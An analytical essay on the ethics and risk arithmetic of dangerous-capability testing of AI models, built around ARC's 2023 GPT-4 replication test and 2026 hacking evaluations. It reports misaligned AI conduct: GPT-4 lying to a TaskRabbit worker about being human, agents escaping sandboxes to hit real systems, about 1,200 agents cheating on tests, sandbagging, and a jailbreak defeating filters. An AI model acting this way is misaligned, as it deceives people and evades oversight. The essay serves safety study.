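# When a risky test of an AI system is justified by the risk that already exists

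## How a safety test can itself cause harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computers or help make a weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist firms run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. But the tests also carry a risk, because testers have to let the system attempt something harmful to find out whether it can do it.

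Suppose a government institute plans to test how well an AI model can hack. The public already uses this model through a chatbot, where filters block most requests for help with an attack. For the test, the institute will switch off the filters, give the model an attacker's tools and tell it to break into a simulated company network. The test might go wrong and harm somebody outside the institute. Can the institute justify the test on the grounds that the model is already in public use, that criminals presumably misuse it already, and that one test adds very little to the existing risk?

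The case is close to ordinary practice. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with leading American models on hacking tasks. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards, which the public versions keep (CAISI, 2026). One task was to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In an earlier round of AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

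### What the tests look for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do it. A capability is dangerous only in relation to someone who could use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment very well does not remove the need to obtain centrifuges.

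Hacking lacks most of these physical obstacles because it takes place entirely on computers. A model in a hacking test therefore actually hacks, rather than just answering questions as it would in an exam about enrichment, and the test is harmless only because of the choice of target.

People often call all such work "red-teaming". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this misleading because red-teaming is only one phase of testing. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as an organised search for weak points in an AI system, often done with the developer's help and under controlled conditions. A red-team test may therefore target the protections around a model as well as the model's abilities. AISI tested both in GPT-5.5. It measured how far the model could get through simulated networks, and separately it looked for a jailbreak, an input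 that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. The safeguards had to stay on during that search because AISI was testing them. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

### Why testers push the model and remove its safeguards

A model rarely shows its full ability in reply to a simple question, so testers use elicitation, which means drawing out the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training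 compute would have.

Attackers can use the same techniques, so a tester who leaves them out will underestimate what attackers could achieve. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, companies commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They also commit to giving their test teams adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

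Developers train models to refuse certain requests, or to say they cannot help, whether or not they can. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview about her work leading a test team at the Alignment Research Center, Barnes said this makes fine-tuning important. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behaviour the tester wants to see, and it can show whether a model that declines a task is able to do it.

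The safeguards in a public AI product, which are the filters, instructions and monitoring that block or catch harmful use, can greatly change a test's results. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of requests for such things as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a permissive version that the outlet describes as the same underlying model, completed 95%. A tester who left the standard safeguards in place would have learned almost nothing about the model's skill at these tasks, because it would have refused most of them.

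What a model can do without its filter matters because somebody may get past the filter or steal the model, and because the developer needs to know how strong the filter should be. Anthropic gives the second reason for its own hacking tests, saying that a detailed understanding of what a model can do allows it to design suitable safeguards and eventually release the model safely. It also describes running such tests without the released models' cyber safeguards as standard. OpenAI (2026) likewise explains that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, not how models ordinarily behave in public.

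That explanation makes the institute's reply weaker than it first looked. The public can use the deployed system, which is the model together with its safeguards and tools. The institute will run the same model without the safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, so it cannot simply assume that the risk of its test already exists outside the institute. However, a filter that can be bypassed with six hours' work does not make the two systems very different, at least for a skilled attacker.

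### Testing before release and after it

Many tests take place before the public has access to the model. According to ExecutiveGov, agreements between CAISI and AI companies let government evaluators test models before release and again after deployment. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

A warning is most useful before release, when the company can still hold the model back. But it is harder then to compare the test's risk with existing risk, because the public isn't using the model yet. The tester can only refer to what other models already do, or to what this one will do once it is released. The model may still pose some risk before release. Barnes thought that use inside a laboratory or by early customers could be almost as risky as release to everyone.

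After a model is released, a test can be compared with real use, and testing is still worthwhile. Shevlane and colleagues recommend it because users find applications that nobody foresaw and developers keep changing the model. How people can respond to the results depends on how the company distributes the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and AISI notes that these options are permanently lost. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after its release. By then the findings could warn defenders, but no one could recall the model.

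Some models are available only to selected users. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 in August 2026 by invitation only and without the filters used on Fable 5, a related model that was generally available. A tester of Mythos 5 could not cite the public's use of Fable 5 as if the public were using Mythos 5 itself.

### Four ways a test can do harm

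The most direct danger is that the model acts on real people or systems. Testers normally run a model in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. But the sandbox may have a fault, the model may find a way out, or the testers may have deliberately connected it to the internet so that it can download tools as an attacker would. For example, the model in the institute's test could get stuck, search online for another way in and attack the website of an unrelated small business. It could do this without being told to, and may even mistake the site for part of the simulation.

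Shevlane and colleagues described this hazard in 2023. Their examples were distress to online workers who don't know they are dealing with a model and, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself, in which the copies actually spread. By then, a test of GPT-4 had already put a model in contact with an unsuspecting person. The Record reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed, within three weeks of one another, that AI agents had affected real-world systems during tests. Harm to outsiders is the main subject here because it has the best evidence. The organisations responsible have published accounts of actual cases, whereas the evidence for the other dangers rests more on argument and experiments.

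A test can also leave behind a dangerous model or dataset. If a team fine-tunes a model until it no longer refuses to write attack code and writes it better than before, a thief could copy the model from the team's server. Others could also train their own models on the test data. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying off-the-shelf methods to an existing model and doing work that would count as a research contribution in its own right. They compare the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger properties to study it. Barnes conceded that her team might in some cases be the main people training models for nefarious behaviour. In those cases, a tester can hardly justify the work by saying that everybody else is doing it.

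Outside testers add to this exposure because more people then handle the least protected versions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) accepts that deeper access increases the security challenges. But it argues that deeper access also helps testers miss fewer dangers, and that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably keep the security challenges under control.

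Publishing a test's results can cause harm even when the test itself goes perfectly. If a report included the wording of a jailbreak like the one AISI found before the company had repaired the weakness, any reader with an account could use it. Sometimes the result alone is dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They also worry that rival developers may learn from shared results that they have fallen behind, and neglect safety to catch up. A tester can reduce this danger by releasing the finding and withholding the method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly suggests that companies and countries may have a common interest in warning one another that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, while techniques for drawing out more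 dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

A test may also make a model look safe when it isn't, and a company may release the model because of that result. For example, testers might use plain prompts and find that the model fails at every attack, so the company releases it with light safeguards. Some months later, users might discover a better way of prompting the model that makes the attacks succeed. Something similar happened with GPT-3, though without a disaster. The model had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

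A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may only have needed better prompts or tools, or may have held back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. Precautions can make this problem worse. A short test with all filters on and no outside connection would be the safest for outsiders, but it would also be among the most likely to miss a dangerous ability.

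### Baseline, added risk and share

The institute's reply compares two amounts of expected harm, meaning possible harms weighted by their likelihood. The baseline, or background risk, is the expected harm if the institute does not run the test. In the opening case, much of it comes from people who misuse the public model. The added risk is the expected harm that the test's direct effects add to the baseline, not counting the benefit of what the test reveals. The share is the added risk divided by the baseline.

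Suppose, to use invented numbers, that we would expect 200 break-ins over some period without the test and 201 with it. The test then adds one expected break-in, about half a per cent of the total. When the institute says that its test "adds very little", it may mean that one break-in is few or that half a per cent is a small share, which are separate claims.

The benefit of a test is the value of its information, which is the expected harm avoided because people act on the result, for instance by strengthening a filter or delaying a release. A wrong "safe" result lowers this value, and can make it negative, because it does harm through the decisions people base on it. The added risk includes attacks on outsiders, the theft of a specially trained model and what criminals learn from a publication.

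## The argument from the GPT-4 test of 2023

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made an earlier version of the institute's argument in defence of a test of GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it disclosed that ARC, an outside group, had tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread by itself. Some readers thought the test reckless. Christiano answered that the test was much less likely to lead to disaster than the release of GPT-4 was, and ARC's evaluation team later adopted a similar comparison as a standard for its own work. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the argument could apply to any test of a system that other people will use anyway.

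### What ARC did

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which would mean making money, renting computers and installing copies of itself on them without human help. ARC described the test in *GPT-4*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often debate the risk of an AI takeover. Barnes's team told the model that it was running on a cloud server and that it could run code, use a browser, reason in writing and hand tasks to fresh copies of itself. The prompt also gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. The team first had the model write plans and judged whether they could work. Then they had it attempt individual steps, such as using money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a new server.

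A researcher went through these steps with the model, ran its commands on a real server and added the results to the prompt. When the model failed, the team sometimes corrected its mistakes to see how far it was from success. The researchers staged the most harmful parts. For example, the targets of phishing (fake messages meant to get someone's password) were ARC employees or people who had agreed to take part. In some cases the researchers just told the model that it had stolen someone's identity, to see what it would do next.

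At least one person took part without knowing it. The model needed an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, but it could not open one without solving such a puzzle. The evaluation team, now called METR, had told the model to hire a human for the job and had supplied a fake name, a debit card with $250 on it and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model had no working browser, so a researcher acted as one, clicking and typing as the model instructed. METR published the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*.

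The model offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account in about 15 minutes, but logging in required another puzzle. The model proposed to give it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this thought with a hint that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles, and the model went back to the worker for help. After solving one puzzle, the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning, which the worker could not see, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but the answer came too late for the website to accept it, and the researcher ended the run to avoid troubling the worker further.

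*AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents this as sophisticated social engineering, while acknowledging that humans gave the model a great deal of help. The transcript supports both descriptions, since the model made up the lie but the researcher had the idea of returning to the worker. Every message passed through the researcher, who could have held it back for safety. ARC said that the researcher would have taken over if the model had written anything likely to give the worker a bad experience, but the researcher let the lie through.

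The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating autonomously. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and tested only early versions. The version that OpenAI released could work with longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the early versions. ARC's test was therefore milder than it might have been, which made it safer but less informative about the released version.

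The team soon tightened its procedure. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of four agents, built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks related to replication. A human overseer checked any action that would affect the real world before allowing it. Overseers generally intercepted messages to outsiders, and sometimes replied as the recipient. The phishing task targeted a real student who had consented, and the overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves. They no longer helped an agent that got stuck, although they did override its refusals. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team could thus study much the same abilities without involving a stranger, though a researcher's improvised replies may differ from a stranger's.

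### Christiano's comparison

Christiano briefly defended the test in the LessWrong thread. Given the details of ARC's test and OpenAI's plans, he thought the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the deployment of GPT-4 was. He thought the difference was even larger between the test and the training of GPT-5. He also thought that people were at much greater risk of underestimating models and walking into danger than of causing an accident during an evaluation.

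Christiano compared probabilities rather than expected harms, which was reasonable because the harm on both sides was the same, AI systems seizing power from humans. But his comparison therefore covered only takeover, not lesser harms such as the deception of a gig worker. One could make a similar comparison for deception, since GPT-4's users would presumably deceive far more people with it than ARC did, but Christiano did not.

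He also likened some of ARC's work to gain-of-function research and wrote that ARC had to handle the risk carefully, especially as models became more intelligent and if it took up riskier methods such as fine-tuning. He suspected that careful testers could make the ratio between the two dangers extremely favourable, but only if they did the work. On this view, a tester has to do that work again for each new model, and cannot rely on ARC's case without supervision like ARC's.

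Barnes said in June 2023 that if her team's work was not very dangerous compared with what everyone else was doing with the models, this suggested that the risk might be lower than the team had thought. She said it also made it more important to measure the danger and warn people to stop.

If others have done something similar without disaster, that is evidence that one more trial will be safe. For example, if thousands of people have given a model a browser and nothing terrible has happened, a tester can probably give it one too. Such evidence is better for common accidents than for rare catastrophes, and it may not apply to the next model. The need for a warning concerns the benefit of the test, because a warning can prevent more harm where there is more danger. Neither consideration implies that a tester may add some harm because others add more.

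### The standard and the committee

When ARC Evals, now called METR, appointed a committee to oversee its work, it wrote in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that it was responsible for ensuring that it did not impose unreasonable risk on society. It said it should impose risks only when they are small compared with those AI developers impose and bring commensurate benefits. The team acknowledged that poorly supervised experiments, or publishing its methods in full, could cause harm.

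This standard is stricter than Christiano's comment because it requires a benefit, but looser in what it compares the test's risk with. Christiano compared one test with the release of the model under test, while the standard refers to the risks that developers impose in general. A test's risk could be tiny relative to the total risk from AI developers and still be large relative to the risk from one modest model. The standard also permits more risk as developers become more reckless, unless the word "unreasonable" sets an absolute limit. The team did not say whether it does, or put numbers on "small" or "commensurate".

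The committee advises the team on the activities with the highest potential for catastrophic damage, and may criticise the team publicly if it believes the team has failed in its responsibility. It cannot legally bind the team. Before the committee existed, Barnes had described a board to which her team would have to make its case before running experiments, partly because the team might be too excited about playing with the models to judge the risk well. Having to make a case to a board is a weaker requirement than needing its permission. If the team went ahead against the committee's advice, the committee could only object, though public criticism from its own advisers might well hurt a group whose work depends on being trusted.

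It is unclear whether the committee still exists. METR describes its funding, conflict-of-interest policy and partnerships on its About page, but does not mention the committee there. It also does not seem to have announced that the committee was disbanded.

### The argument in four premises

Christiano's comment and the team's standard leave some of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

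1. The baseline exists whatever the tester does.
2. The test adds little to the baseline.
3. The test may bring the total risk below the baseline, because people can act on what it reveals.
4. An added risk that is small by comparison, and useful, is permissible.

If all four are true, the tester may run the test. The first three are factual claims about a particular test, so they can be true of one test and false of another.

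ARC had good grounds for treating the risk of releasing GPT-4 as given, because it had not trained the model and did not decide whether to release it. But a company that tests its own model can cancel the release. If it argues that the test adds little to the danger of releasing the model, it is comparing the test with a danger that the company itself would create.

The baseline for an outside test depends on whether the company would release the model without it. One of ARC's defenders wrote that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 unless ARC had found something extremely dangerous. If so, the baseline included the release, since ARC could not have stopped it by refusing to run the test. But if a company will release a model only after an outside test, perhaps because a law requires one, the baseline excludes the harm from the release. The tester could then compare the test's risk only with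 the risk that exists while the company holds the model back.

The claim that the test added little risk was plausible in 2023 because the model often lost its way in long tasks and a researcher checked each step. ARC also did not have the model's weights and could not fine-tune it. The claim would be false if the testers made the model more dangerous than anyone else had, which Barnes conceded might happen. It would also be false if the supervision failed, or if the supervisor could not recognise a dangerous step. If enough testers make the same calculation, their tests could together add substantial risk even though each adds little.

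A test can reduce the total risk only if its result is roughly right and somebody acts on it. ARC's result did not stop the release of GPT-4. One participant in the *GPT-4* thread said that the evaluations by Barnes's team did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and were best seen as practice in running evaluations and building the institutions for them. The benefit of such practice is real, but it comes slowly and is hard to measure. False reassurance was also a particular danger with GPT-4, because the public received a more capable version than ARC had tested.

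Publishing the results could also speed up other developers. Christiano addressed this later in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, arguing that developers who underestimate their systems are less likely to take adequate precautions, and that governments react to evidence of dangerous capabilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration. He also wrote that small groups should not act unilaterally against consensus estimates of risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and said that majority opposition would make him more sceptical. By the same reasoning, a tester's private estimate that a test adds little risk would not be enough to justify it if most informed people disagreed.

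The remaining premise, that a small and useful addition to existing risk is permissible, is moral, so someone could accept all the facts and still reject it. It is false if the test exceeds an absolute ceiling on added risk, or if the people exposed to that risk are entitled to refuse. It also needs qualifying, because a test's usefulness does not justify the extra risk if the tester could learn the same thing more safely. ARC could probably have asked an employee to play the gig worker, as it did for some of its phishing victims and as Kinniment and colleagues later did as a general rule.

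### The debate on LessWrong

The most persistent critic on the forum, a pseudonymous user named Dyingwithdignity1, asked readers to imagine that someone had discovered a new strain of Ebola and wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic. The critic said a sensible scientist would study it in a laboratory of biosafety level 4, the strictest level, rather than spray it around an airport's baggage check and wait. The critic thought ARC's test was closer to the airport experiment.

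A defender replied that handing GPT-4 to ARC was like moving a virus from a wet market into a level 4 laboratory, because security was much looser both before and after the test. Dyingwithdignity1 disagreed, arguing that a real equivalent would have been a computer with no outside connection, whereas ARC had used cloud servers and people who did not know what they were dealing with.

The defender compared ARC's precautions with OpenAI's release, and the critic compared them with the best precautions available. The airport example also leaves out the important fact that somebody else was about to release the virus. Another user tried to repair it by imagining researchers who intend to put a virus in the tacos they sell, but first give it to a second group to see whether it is dangerous. That is surely better than selling the tacos untested. The critic answered that the second group had just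 passed the virus to another taco stand and watched to see whether everyone died. The planned sale is a good reason to test the virus, but not to test it at a taco stand if a laboratory is available.

The defenders' main reply was that others already had less closely controlled access. OpenAI's employees, Microsoft and various customers had been using GPT-4 for some time. One defender argued that if the model had been clever enough to manipulate ARC's staff into helping it escape, it would already have escaped with the help of thousands of less cautious people, some of whom had access to its weights. The public release was also only weeks away, and after that anyone could build a program that let GPT-4 browse the web freely, with no researcher checking its actions.

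Earlier access is a weaker reply than it looks, because letting employees chat with a model is different from giving it tools, money and an instruction to gain power. The approaching release is a better reply, since the public would soon be able to try most of what ARC had tried. Some of the alarm also came from the critic's mistaken belief, which a defender corrected, that ARC had let the model try to copy itself to another server.

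Dyingwithdignity1 doubted that a human supervisor could help much, because a dangerous system's instructions might not look dangerous. This was not a serious problem with GPT-4, which the critic did not consider dangerous. But the critic feared the precedent, because GPT-6 might be dangerous, and the same test on a dangerous system could be the end of everything. The defender called ARC's work a great precedent, because the alternative at the time was to deploy models without any such testing. The defender also expected ARC to improve its security as models became more dangerous.

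Part of the critic's fear has since come true, though without the catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, models attacked real targets during tests, and Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* noted that many of the models had their regular cybersecurity guardrails switched off. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's investigators found that around 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to cheat on the tests in that case. The investigators judged that they could not feasibly analyse the records by hand in the time they had, whereas in 2023 a researcher had gone through GPT-4's actions one at a time. ARC's precedent is hard to blame for what happened at OpenAI, because ARC supervised its test closely and OpenAI's agents lacked that supervision.

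The critic also objected to the use of unwitting subjects, and called hiring the TaskRabbit worker probably unethical at the least. A defender answered that GPT-4 already had access to thousands of unwitting people. The critic replied that OpenAI's own employees had known what they were testing. The defender added that the worker was never in danger, because an ARC employee passed on every message and would have stopped a harmful one. That is a fair answer about the risk, but the worker was still deceived. Whether ARC needed the worker's consent is a separate question from how much risk the test added.

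One defender of the testing estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at around 80%, but put the chance that such a catastrophe would come from an ARC test going wrong at far below 1%. The same person thought there was a more than 1% chance that ARC's testing would save the world, for instance by giving a warning that made the laboratories slow down.

This defence depends more on the other two estimates than on the 80%, because the tests need only be more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The size of the existing danger still matters, because the chance of preventing a catastrophe cannot be greater than the chance that one would otherwise happen. Someone who put the total danger at half a per cent could not also believe that testing had a one per cent chance of averting it. The defender did not explain how to arrive at any of the three figures.

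## How to calculate the risk a test adds

A tester who says that a test adds little risk should be able to show where the figure comes from. The usual method is to multiply how often something could go wrong, how likely it is to go wrong each time, and how bad the result would be. For the danger that a model harms outsiders during a test, the added risk T is:

T = N × p × H

N is the number of runs, where a run is one attempt by one AI agent at one task. The chance that a single run causes serious harm outside the test is p, and H is the average size of that harm when it happens. With B for the baseline:

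share = T / B

Safety engineers have long defined risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many international product-safety standards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues multiply probability by severity to calculate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI.

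The formula covers only harm from the runs. The risk that someone steals a specially trained model does not depend on N in the same way, because a thief needs to copy the model only once. Theft and careless publication each need a separate term, or the tester will underestimate the added risk.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that people use a public model a billion times a year, and that one use in a billion leads to a serious break-in at some company. The baseline is one expected break-in a year. An institute tests the model in 1,000 runs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a similar break-in. The test adds 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 expected break-ins, which is 10% of the baseline.

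A test run in this example is 100,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary use, but there are a million times fewer test runs. The test would add more than the whole baseline if each run were over a million times as dangerous as an ordinary use. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Added risk, in ordinary break-ins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | 10% |
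| Chance per run is 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Chance per run is 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Chance per run is 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000% |
| The test has 10 runs | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| The test has 20,000 runs | 2 | 200% |
| Each break-in does 20 times the damage | 2 | 200% |
| The public uses the model only 10 million times a year | 0.1 | 1,000% |

Most people would probably call a share of 0.1% negligible, but nobody would say that of 200%. The test in the last row is as dangerous as before, and its share is larger only because the baseline is smaller. The choice of baseline can therefore affect the share as much as anything the tester does.

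### Where the numbers come from

The number of runs is the easiest to find, because the tester decides it. Each attempt at a task counts as a run, so a test of 40 tasks with 30 attempts each has 1,200 runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report test results. One Anthropic result was a count of tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts per task.

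The chance of harm per run is the hardest to estimate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, splits it into the chance of a failure and the chance that the failure leads to harm despite the controls. In the invented example, an agent might have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping the sandbox, and an escaped agent might have a 1 in 100 chance of seriously harming someone, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm per run. The tester can study the first chance fairly safely, for instance by putting the sandbox inside a second one and counting how often agents escape the inner one. The second chance is much harder to measure without exposing outsiders to the agents.

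Testers can also estimate how often a model will do something it has not yet done. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of several hundred queries, even if it had never given one. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so the researchers could extend the trend to much larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

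That is impressive for such rare events, but an error of a factor of ten could make a share of 100% look like 10%. The misuse forecasts were about answers on dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. An agent that spends hours trying to break into a network may be harder to forecast.

Without better data, a tester can ask experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask them for a most likely value and a range for each term, then combine the answers in a simulation that draws many random values from those ranges. The top of a range can dominate the result. Suppose the institute thinks the chance per run is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The middle value gives a share of 10%, but the average of the three gives 37%. Testers can check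 such guesses against real incidents, though there have been few so far.

The size of the harm depends partly on whether anyone can stop or repair it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reduces the estimated damage by the chance that someone detects it in time and can then undo it. For example, if a break-in would do $1 million of damage, with an 80% chance of noticing it in time and then a 50% chance of undoing it, the expected damage is $600,000. The paper warns that a capable attacker hides its traces, so recovery is least likely when the damage is greatest.

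The test's harm and the baseline also need to be in the same unit. Money works for stolen property, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that it is a poor measure of other harms, such as damage to freedom of expression. They suggest that one can still rank such harms by severity. A ranking helps a tester decide which harms to worry about first, but the tester cannot multiply a rank by a probability to get T.

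Gasiola and colleagues also warn that an average can hide an extreme outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, but many people would not treat the two alike. A tester who thinks a catastrophe is possible should therefore include it in the average and also report its probability separately.

### Why "the model is already public" does not settle the question

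Public use gives evidence about the deployed system, but the institute will not be running that system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to draw out the harm, what they count as harmful and which cases they sample.

Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for published weights, because people can then retrain the model, strip out its safety layers and build it into autonomous tools. These values are rough assumptions about misuse by criminals rather than accidents in tests, but testers do many of the same things to a model.

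The instruction to attack probably makes the largest difference between the risk of a test and the risk of ordinary use. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes OpenAI's explanation that one of its evaluations prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation. Every run of a hacking test is an attempted attack, while very few ordinary users ask for anything like that. If one ordinary use in 100,000 were an attempted attack, and one attempt in 10,000 did serious harm, the chance of serious harm from an ordinary use would be one in a billion, as in the invented example.

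Unlike a criminal, a tester aims the model at a simulated company, so an agent in a properly isolated test has to escape before it can harm anyone. Internet access removes that obstacle. In the invented example, an open connection could raise the chance of harm per run from 1 in 10,000 to as much as 1 in 100, though an agent that leaves the simulation by accident may be less dangerous than one that has broken out. AISI's *Incident Report* describes open internet access as one of the "deliberately permissive conditions" of its tests.

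AISI also disables some safety filters, and OpenAI ran its evaluation without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. Removing filters can greatly change what a model will attempt, as it did with the permissive version of GPT-5.6. The danger to outsiders may not rise as much, because completing a request in a sandbox is harmless. But a record of safe public use is little evidence of what a permissive version will do.

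Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to cause serious harm. If each step had a one in a million chance of doing so, a run of 100 steps would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance and a run of 1,000 steps about a 1 in 1,000 chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* claims that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but that is true only if later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones. They could be if, for instance, an agent tries more extreme methods after the obvious ones fail. Longer runs also allow a model to achieve more. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved its results on a simulated network attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

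Extra training can change the chance too, and there is no public record at all for a version that only the testers have used.

The main reason a test might add little risk is that it involves few runs. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while public models process billions a day. Close supervision can also make a test run safer than an ordinary one, because someone may stop the agent before it reaches an outsider. The institute may therefore be right that its test adds little risk. But it has to show that the small number of runs outweighs the greater danger of each run, and it can't do that just by pointing out that the model is public.

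### What a clean record shows

Suppose the institute has already done 300 test runs without harming anyone. The chance of harm may still be above zero, because a small chance would often produce the same record. If each run has a chance p of causing harm and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the largest p that would still produce a harmless record at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

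After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of serious break-ins is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so the institute can reasonably rule out higher rates. It cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would mean about five serious break-ins in the next 1,000 runs. Kaur calculates that 299 clean runs are enough for an upper bound of 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of damage by AI agents, likewise calls for a few hundred runs under each set of conditions before anyone claims a rate below 1%.

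The invented example assumed that the chance of a break-in is below 1 in 10,000 per run. The institute would need about 30,000 clean runs to show this. Even if all 1,000 runs of its test were clean, the upper bound would be 0.3% per run. The expected number of break-ins in another 1,000 runs could then be as high as three, or 300% of the baseline. After any number of clean runs, the bound still allows about three expected harmful events in the same number of further runs.

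A clean record alone therefore cannot show that a test of the same size adds little risk. Kaur similarly concludes that when a harm is rare enough, clean results on any benchmark of practical size cannot establish safety, and other evidence is needed. For a hacking test, that evidence might be a thorough check of the sandbox, or the fact that the computers have no physical connection to the outside.

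Drug researchers have the same problem when they see no side effects in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. Similarly, an AI tester who never checks the traffic leaving the sandbox may record no harmful events even if some occurred. If monitoring would catch only half of all harmful events, 300 runs with none detected put the upper bound on the rate of harmful events at about 2% per run instead of 1%.

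Gasiola and colleagues point out that treating an event as impossible because nobody has observed it also rewards companies for collecting little data. The rule of three removes this incentive, because fewer runs give a higher upper bound on the event's probability. But applying the rule requires the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* notes that a reported rate of 0% does not establish that there were no events unless the developer gives that number and explains its rounding.

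### How small risks add up

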